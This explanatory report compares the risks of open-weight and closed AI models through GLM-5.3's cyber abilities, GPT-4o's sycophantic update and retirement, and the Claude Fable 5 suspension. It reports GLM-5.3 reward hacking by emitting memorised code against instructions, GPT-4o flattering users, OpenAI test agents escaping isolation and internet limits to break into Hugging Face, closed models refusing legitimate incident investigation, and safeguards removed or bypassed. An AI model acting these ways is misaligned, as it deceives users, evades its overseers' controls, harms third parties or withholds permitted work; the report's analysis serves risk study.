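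Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the two models share a base model and that Z.ai attributes all the improvement to further training. If so, GLM-5.2 was arguably riskier than its test scores suggested, because a well-funded group could have tried similar training on the published weights.

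Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai then warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards.

Accounts of who had access during those two weeks differ slightly. Axios reports that only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reports that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could already use it. Both can be true if subscribers got a restricted version. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* supports this reading, as it reports that Z.ai said it would reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity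 functions for verified users.

Press reports also disagree about GLM-5.3's size. ChinaTechNews gives 753 billion parameters and eWeek 700 billion, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion. The same article reports that Z.ai released the model under the MIT licence, as DeepSeek did with R1.

A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia AI later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so it isn't a neutral observer. The delay was short, and Z.ai announced its length before finishing its checks, which suggests that it expected to publish the weights regardless of the results.

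### Anthropic's comparison: 50 successes and 56

The main evidence that the two models are similar comes from ExploitBench, a public test developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each one, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can.

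*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7 per cent).

This difference is too small to mean much. If the attempts were independent, its standard error would be about 2.3 points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from a 3-point lead for GLM-5.3 to a 6-point lead for Mythos Preview. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about half the time. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the 410 attempts were spread over 41 vulnerabilities, about ten each, and a model that exploits a flaw once may well do so again.

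The result therefore doesn't show that Mythos Preview is better, but it doesn't prove that the models are equal either. Mythos Preview could still have a 6-point lead, which would mean it succeeded about one and a half times as often as GLM-5.3.

Anthropic also ran an internal test in which a model has to take control of what a program does next. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 of 100 randomly selected tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. Four successes are weak evidence of progress, because if GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 were equally good, all four would still come from GLM-5.3 about 6 per cent of the time.

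Other tests paired the models with human researchers. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page. A smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, built an exploit from two Chrome flaws that were already public. That exploit took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40. Experts guided this work, so it is better evidence of what a skilled attacker could do than of what a beginner could.

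#### Did the model remember the answers?

A model may do well on such tests because it has seen the software before. Irregular, a security company, planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered version, which is much easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar software.

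V8 is also open source, so memory may have helped the models on ExploitBench. But Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so this is more reason to doubt the absolute scores than the comparison between the two models. The previously unknown flaws that GLM-5.3 found with Anthropic's researchers are also harder to explain by memory alone.

In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means getting the desired result by breaking the rules of the task. This is also a concern for defenders, who may want to give the model access to their own systems.

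#### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and a free model with similar abilities is bad for its business. It also has a reason to defend its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Outsiders can download GLM-5.3 and run the public test themselves, but few people can check the Mythos Preview results because Anthropic decides who may use the model. CAISI is one of the few bodies that have tested Mythos Preview.

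### Why CAISI puts GLM-5.3 behind

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI considered GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cybersecurity but estimated that it was about four months behind the leading US systems. CAISI's assessment sounds less alarming than Anthropic's description of the model.

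The two conclusions are mostly compatible because they compare GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, which dates from April. CAISI compared it with the best US models, which had improved since then. Four months before GLM-5.3's announcement was mid-April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The results on ExploitBench fit this explanation.

| Tester | What the score counts | GLM-5.2 (%) | GLM-5.3 (%) | Mythos Preview (%) | Mythos 5 (%) |
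|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Steps towards an exploit | 21.4 | – | 57.2 | – |
| Z.ai | Probably also steps | – | 54.4 | – | 78.0 |
| Anthropic | Complete exploits only | – | 12.2 | 13.7 | – |

Anthropic also restricts access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's score of 54.4 is close to the 57.2 that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, but far below the 78.0 that Z.ai reports for Mythos 5. Scores from different testers are only roughly comparable, and CNA notes that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's figures when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

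The scoring method also affects the score. CAISI checks for 16 signs of progress, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. If a model shows 9 of the 16 but gets no further, it scores 56 per cent by CAISI's method and zero by Anthropic's. This is how Mythos Preview can score 57 per cent in one row of the table and 14 per cent in another.

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a rival to Mythos 5 mainly at finding flaws. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm vulnerabilities, Z.ai reported scores of 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5. It acknowledged that GLM-5.3 was far behind at building exploits. GLM-5.3 completed 130 exploit-building tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

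Irregular's results also put GLM-5.3 behind the leading US models. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, although the Straits Times notes that the tests weren't identical.

### How well do the safeguards work?

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 explains its methods much better than the press coverage of its DeepSeek evaluation did. CAISI downloaded the GLM-5.2 weights and ran them on its own servers, and it used the closed models through their companies' services. It switched off the closed models' filters to measure capability, so those scores compare the models themselves. It kept the filters on for the safeguard tests, which therefore compare what a member of the public would get.

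GLM-5.2's safeguards worked fairly well when the danger was obvious. CAISI gave it 30 requests for clearly malicious purposes such as sabotage, and it refused most of them, even with a public jailbreak. It also resisted all 31 public attacks that try to hijack an agent with planted instructions, a test on which DeepSeek's models had done badly the year before.

However, GLM-5.2 never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to develop an exploit step by step. These tasks look much like legitimate security work. Similarly, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit.

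Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but those systems don't come with the weights. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anyone with the weights can also remove the trained refusals cheaply. Kumari reports that Anthropic weakened these refusals while keeping most of the model's ordinary abilities.

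Irregular saw no refusals from GLM-5.3 in its 13 scenarios. Z.ai didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings. Its public case for the release dates from August, before Anthropic and Irregular published their results.

### Four months or seven?

Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 are one example of the capability lag. Before GLM-5.3 came out, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to measure this lag for cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier.

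AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. Models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier.

The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a company network. The main simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. A model may also get stuck because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skills for the next step.

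| Source of estimate | Open-weight model | What was compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Cyber skills | 6–10 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber skills | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber skills | About 4 |
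| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber skills | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |

The two estimates for GLM-5.3 conflict. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI and puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier, which would be January or February 2026, well before Mythos Preview. If Barry is right, the close result on ExploitBench overstates GLM-5.3's overall cyber ability. Z.ai trained the model heavily on this kind of work, so it may be stronger there than elsewhere.

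Epoch AI's average lag of four months covers general ability, so open-weight models could be further behind on cyber skills than on most other things, although the CAISI estimate doesn't suggest this. All these figures are imprecise, because a lag in months depends on when companies released their closed models and leaves out any time they were already using those models internally.

AISI concluded that the gap had narrowed since 2025, but warned that this didn't show whether open-weight models would match the large jump in cyber skills it had seen in April 2026 from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Weeks later, GLM-5.3 seems to have matched at least part of that jump.

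AISI's results may slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them. These models are also cheaper to run. One long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make up for some of the lag by making more attempts.

#### Kimi K3

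Capability didn't rise smoothly between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI jointly tested it and published the results on 23 July, so governments had at least a preliminary account before the weights were due.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an exploit can run any code the attacker wants. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

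In the simulated attack "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading US models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real attacks would generally be harder.

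### What the head start achieved

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 129 days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights about two weeks later, so defenders in Project Glasswing had a little under five months before anyone could download a model with roughly similar skill at writing exploits. Barry estimates that open-weight models haven't yet caught up across the whole range of cyber skills, so by that measure the head start is longer.

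The restriction accounts for at most part of that time. Z.ai would still have needed months to train a comparable model if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone. The restriction kept attackers from using Mythos Preview itself in the meantime. How much this helped depends on how well Anthropic's safeguards would have worked on a public version.

Other closed models also limited the advantage. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the public could use with safeguards, scored 40.7 per cent on ExploitBench, below Mythos Preview's 57.2. But on CAISI's set of 285 capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5 per cent and Mythos Preview 65.6. By that measure, people outside Glasswing had a tool about as good, unless OpenAI's safeguards blocked its use.

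Defenders did use the time. Fasano and colleagues report that the Glasswing participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is an impressive number, but it doesn't show how many of the flaws were fixed. Someone has to confirm each flaw and write a patch, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. The number of patches installed would be a much better measure of what the programme achieved.

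A patch can also help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was. ExploitBench tests this by giving a model the flawed software and the patch and asking it to write the exploit. A model that does this well is dangerous to anyone slow to update. Chmura warned in April that Mythos would shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack, and expected more attacks on known but unpatched flaws. GLM-5.3 makes a similar ability available to people no company has vetted, so organisations that took part in Glasswing may still be exposed if they haven't installed their own fixes.

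### The case against restricting the model

Restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview leaves most defenders without it. A volunteer who maintains small but widely used software needs to find flaws as much as a large company does, but is much less likely to get access from Anthropic. According to CNA, Z.ai argued at the launch of GLM-5.3 that open-source developers and smaller security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few closed-model companies controlling them.

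Z.ai's Open Source Shield initiative is meant to audit selected open-source projects and give them access to GLM-5.3 for defence. traeai reports that Z.ai also released OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for vulnerabilities. ChinaTechNews reports Z.ai's claim that the model had already found over 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including one in code written four decades ago. Z.ai counted these itself, so they aren't directly comparable with the 10,000 from Glasswing.

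Defenders can also run open weights privately, and no provider can withdraw the model during an emergency. Investigators of a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders too.

Some critics think restriction matters less than either company suggests. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos, which are often more expensive and harder to get. It also says that Aisle, a security company, claims its system beat Mythos in several tests. Aisle sells a competing product, so this claim needs independent confirmation.

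Lawfare goes further and calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should put less effort into export bans and compulsory guardrails and more into securing their own systems and those of companies. The arrival of GLM-5.3 within five months is fairly good evidence for the first claim. But delaying bad actors' access can still be worthwhile, even if they eventually get it. Most of the benefit comes from the work done during the delay, and governments need time to secure their systems.

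The argument for wide access is strongest for finding flaws, because the software's owner can then fix them. It is weaker for developing exploits, because an attacker needs only one that works against one organisation, while defenders have to patch every copy of the software. Z.ai seemed to accept this distinction when it reserved the most sensitive functions for verified users, but it couldn't maintain that restriction for people who run the model themselves.

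Anthropic could also have widened access to Glasswing sooner, or scanned small projects' code for them. Either option would have given more defenders some of the benefit while Anthropic kept the weights. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took Anthropic's side in the wider dispute. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that he responded to Z.ai within days, warning about open-weight models with cyber skills close to the best. OpenAI also sells closed models, so it shares Anthropic's commercial interest.

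### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, three months after the release of GLM-5.3, Z.ai and Concordia AI published the framework mentioned earlier for managing the risks of open-weight models. It covers only models at or near the frontier in some dangerous area. Tse and colleagues divide risk management into six stages.

1. **Identify the risks.** These include deliberate misuse and accidents, such as one flaw spreading to every product built on the same model.
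2. **Set thresholds.** Developers decide in advance which outcomes are unacceptable ("red lines") and which are early warnings ("yellow lines").
3. **Analyse the model.** They test altered versions, compare the model with existing ones, and test again after any major change.
4. **Evaluate the result.** They place the model in a green, yellow or red zone, which determines how they may release it.
5. **Reduce the risk.** They favour measures that survive publication, such as filtering the training data.
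6. **Govern the process.** This covers the company's internal rules and oversight from outside.

The most important difference from a framework for closed models is in the second stage. Developers can't choose who downloads open weights, and one skilled team can remove the safeguards and share the result with people who couldn't have removed them. Tse and colleagues therefore want an open-weight model to count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one.

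Suppose a company is willing to sell access to closed models that score up to 60 on a test of hacking skill. Under the framework, it might have to set the limit for open weights at 45, and it would have to apply that limit to the score after a skilled attacker had altered the model. The company could then sell API access to a model that scores 40 as released but 50 after tampering, but the model would be too dangerous to release with open weights.

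The framework itself gives no such numbers. Developers are supposed to make an overall judgement based on where people will use a model, who might attack with it, what it can do and how well society can cope. This is sensible, since a model becomes less dangerous as defences improve, but it leaves a company a lot of room to reach the answer it wants, and outsiders would have trouble showing that the company had gone beyond what the framework allows.

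A developer may publish a model in the green zone in full, provided that the risk would still be acceptable without its safeguards. It should restrict access to a yellow-zone model or release it in stages, and suspend the release of a red-zone model. If a published model later turns out to be in the red zone, other organisations have to limit the damage.

Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. They explain the order of the steps but don't say which zone the model was in or what the evaluations found. By the framework's standard, two weeks of staged access shouldn't make a yellow model publishable. Z.ai would need evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable in altered copies too. Anthropic's tests make that harder to believe, though they don't settle how much risk society can absorb.

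The dispute over what to compare GLM-5.3 with also affects the third stage. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing and outside audits for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests for models that match them, and lighter checks for models well below them. GLM-5.3 roughly matched the best closed model of April on one test but was well behind the best of September. Because the baseline keeps rising, a company could justify fewer checks by pointing to its rivals' latest release. The framework partly guards against this, because developers are also supposed to review how risk has built up over successive releases.

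Tse and colleagues leave out the risk that people lose control of an AI system, because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. They promise to add the risk if such evidence appears. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 ignored explicit instructions, which is a reason a buyer might want this risk tested, though it doesn't show that open weights caused the problem.

Helping to write the framework doesn't oblige Z.ai to follow it. The rules on testing and release are recommendations for developers in general, and they came out too late to apply to GLM-5.3. Z.ai's next major release will be the first chance to see whether the company publishes test results for an altered version and names the zone it chose.

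## GPT-4o: withdrawing a model after release

Z.ai can't recall the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have downloaded, but OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o, a closed model that it launched in May 2024 and made the default in ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI undid a faulty update within days. It later withdrew the whole model, despite protests from people who relied on it.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints that the model praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans.

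According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company watched usage and feedback over the weekend and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The whole episode lasted roughly five days.

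OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. The second came three days later and described the training. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals to score each answer. The update had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

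An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If the scores stay the same but the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60, and training makes answers like it more common.

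OpenAI called its account an early assessment, and outsiders could do little to check it. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and pointed to differences that might have caused the flattery. But he couldn't see the reward signals or compare the two versions' weights. With open weights, researchers could at least have compared the models' internals.

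### What the tests missed

The four kinds of check OpenAI ran before releasing the update included automated tests of skills such as maths, coding and conversation, which generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. The safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

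The fourth check came closest to catching the fault. Experienced OpenAI staff talk to each new model, and some said this one felt "slightly off". They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from the other checks, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was probably the least suited to finding this fault. Many people enjoy flattery, at least for a while, so a trial that measures whether users like a model may reward the flattery it should detect. OpenAI used thumbs ratings in training and then user preferences in testing, so similar evidence counted twice.

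OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over behaviour such as deception and unreliability, even when the evidence is only an impression. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, but it promised to announce even small updates in future and explain their known limitations. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the company's published rules for its models already had a section against sycophancy. However, OpenAI had not made a test for sycophancy part of its launch process.

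### The same flaw in a downloaded model

OpenAI corrected the problem quickly because it hosted the model. It could see how people were using ChatGPT, had kept the previous version, and could switch everyone back without asking them to do anything. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with the larger gpt-oss model, which had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face and couldn't have been withdrawn in the same way.

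Suppose gpt-oss had come out with GPT-4o's flaw.

| Step | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | A widely downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the flaw | OpenAI sees usage and ratings from all its users | Each host sees its own users, and private copies send nothing back |
| Finding the cause | Only OpenAI has the weights and training records | Anyone can study the weights, but the developer may keep the training records |
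| Making a fix | Only OpenAI can | The developer, a host or a skilled user can |
| Delivering it | OpenAI replaces the model for everyone | Each host or user has to install it |
| Checking that it arrived | OpenAI knows which version it runs | Nobody has a full list of copies |

Flattery in an open model would be hard to notice, because one agreeable answer looks harmless and the pattern only shows across many conversations. Researchers or users complaining online would probably expose it. The developer could then publish corrected weights, and hosts could change their system prompts the same night, as OpenAI did. One advantage of an open model is that a hospital or school that finds the flaw can act without waiting for the developer to agree that it matters.

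Delivering the fix is much harder. A company that fine-tuned the faulty model for its own product has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model and test the result. Unmaintained products and copies on offline machines would keep the flaw. Some people would quite likely keep the old version because they preferred it, since users in a trial had enjoyed the flaw.

However, central control can spread a fault just as quickly. Everyone using ChatGPT's default model got the sycophantic version within about a day, most without knowing that anything had changed. Someone running a downloaded model chooses whether to install an update, and can go back to a saved copy if the update turns out badly. Developers using OpenAI's API had some of this protection because they could choose a dated version of GPT-4o that stayed the same, but only for as long as OpenAI offered it.

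### What a host can see and stop

A company that hosts its own model can also watch for deliberate misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation.

In one case, a group used Claude to research targets, register web domains for phishing emails, break into systems and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It also set up AI agents that tested its malware against security products and altered it until it went undetected. Anthropic considers the group's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. It identified more than 20 organisations the group had targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

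A victim's security team might have found one piece of this malware or one of the emails. Anthropic could also see the planning, including the names of organisations the group was still considering. Anthropic says that in every case it disrupted the activity, used what it learned to improve its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared information with authorities and other companies.

A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can monitor them in much the same way, but nobody can monitor an attacker who runs the model on their own computers.

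Monitoring didn't prevent all the harm in the cases Anthropic describes. The espionage group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. In a separate case, criminals used a victim's stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. When a host closes an attacker's account, the attacker may be able to continue with another company's model or an open-weight one.

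Readers have to take most of this on trust. Anthropic selected the cases and says that they aren't typical, so they can't show how much misuse it catches or misses. It also reports no misuse of its most powerful models apart from one case of distillation. This may mean that their safeguards work, but the company can only count what it detects, and the claim helps to sell its models. Outsiders can check some parts, such as the espionage group's method of attacking people through hotel wifi, which Microsoft had already described in a July report. The main evidence is the conversations with Claude, which only Anthropic holds and could hardly publish in full because they are private.

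Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic requires customers' data for Claude Fable 5 to be retained for 30 days so that it can study and counter attempts to get around the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company admits that this policy has a real downside with customers.

### Retiring GPT-4o

The power to replace a faulty version also lets a company take away one that people want to keep. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in stages.

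| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then restored it as an option for paying users within days |
| 13 February 2026 | Removed it from ChatGPT, after about two weeks' notice |
| 17 February 2026 | Removed "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API version that had followed the one in ChatGPT |
| 3 April 2026 | Ended the last access in ChatGPT, for custom assistants belonging to business and education customers |
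| 14 January 2027 (planned) | Shuts GPT-4o down in the API |

Most of these dates come from *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). The April date comes from OpenAI's help site, and the 2027 date from a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

OpenAI (2026) justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models had taken on the qualities people liked in it. Retiring old models let the company concentrate on the models most people use. But ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so 0.1 per cent could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

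Some users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first removal in August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. One person who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called the sudden loss a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all writing in English, so they can't show what most users thought.

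Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. Among the posts that made a demand, 46 per cent wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42 per cent wanted to keep or regain access. Only 3.5 per cent asked for a permanent solution, such as preserving old versions or releasing the weights. These figures are provisional because Wu has so far checked the reliability of only part of the sorting, on a sample of 200 posts. They suggest that most of the protesters wanted the model to be hosted better rather than to have their own copy.

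Open weights would have let users keep the model, but there was a case for withdrawing it. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who regarded the attachment itself as a safety concern, since users of a model tuned to their emotions may fight to stop its maker from retiring it. If the researcher is right, GPT-4o may have been harming some of the people who most wanted to keep it. Neither the protest posts nor OpenAI's usage figures are enough to establish whether it was.

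The loss to research is easier to establish. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* set out to test the protesters' claim that GPT-4o's successors were colder, which requires running both the old model and the new ones. Wu found that the newest dated version of GPT-4o in the API was from November 2024. OpenAI had said it planned to bring later improvements to a dated version, but it hadn't done so. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the version that people were protesting about in 2026, or the sycophantic one from April 2025. After the API shutdown, they won't be able to run the older versions either.

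OpenAI could reduce this problem without publishing anything by keeping old versions available to researchers who apply for access. The researchers would still depend on OpenAI to approve their applications and keep the service running.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A host can also lose control of its model to a government. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards against hacking. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, three days later, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. The order relied on export controls and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched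 off both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they worded requests in a way that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about the findings. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to Anthropic. A source familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes to comply.

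Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the technique worked only for a narrow, mostly defensive task. It also said that every other model it tried could produce the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order removed a product, but the ability that worried the government was still available in other models. However, Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a lot of money at stake.

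The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after switching it off. By then it had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique over 99 per cent of the time. The filter applies to all users and also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

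Critics of the order suspected it was politically motivated. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to rule out their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition "in every press release".

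Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 four days into the suspension. Axios reported on the excitement about the new model while officials were still debating how to release Fable 5. It also quoted Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, who said Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at the Americans for cutting each other off. The US government could not have switched off GLM-5.2 for people who had already downloaded it. This protects users from a hasty or political order, but it would also protect attackers if a model were too dangerous to leave in use. Anthropic itself thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent legal process based on technical evidence.

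The risk to customers remains. The Commerce Department based its decision on Anthropic's promises to report security risks and to work with the government on future releases. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the department kept the right to reimpose controls if Anthropic breaks those promises or circumstances change. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

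## The Hugging Face intrusion: who investigated and with what

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI hosted the agents and kept records of their work, but took nine days from the start of the intrusion to realise they were responsible. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with closed models, but they refused much of the work, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

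The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to write working exploits. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got round both restrictions. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

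### Who noticed what, and when

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff trace a security alert to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over part of its research systems, makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and cuts them off |
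| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice without knowing whose agents they were |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents intruding on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
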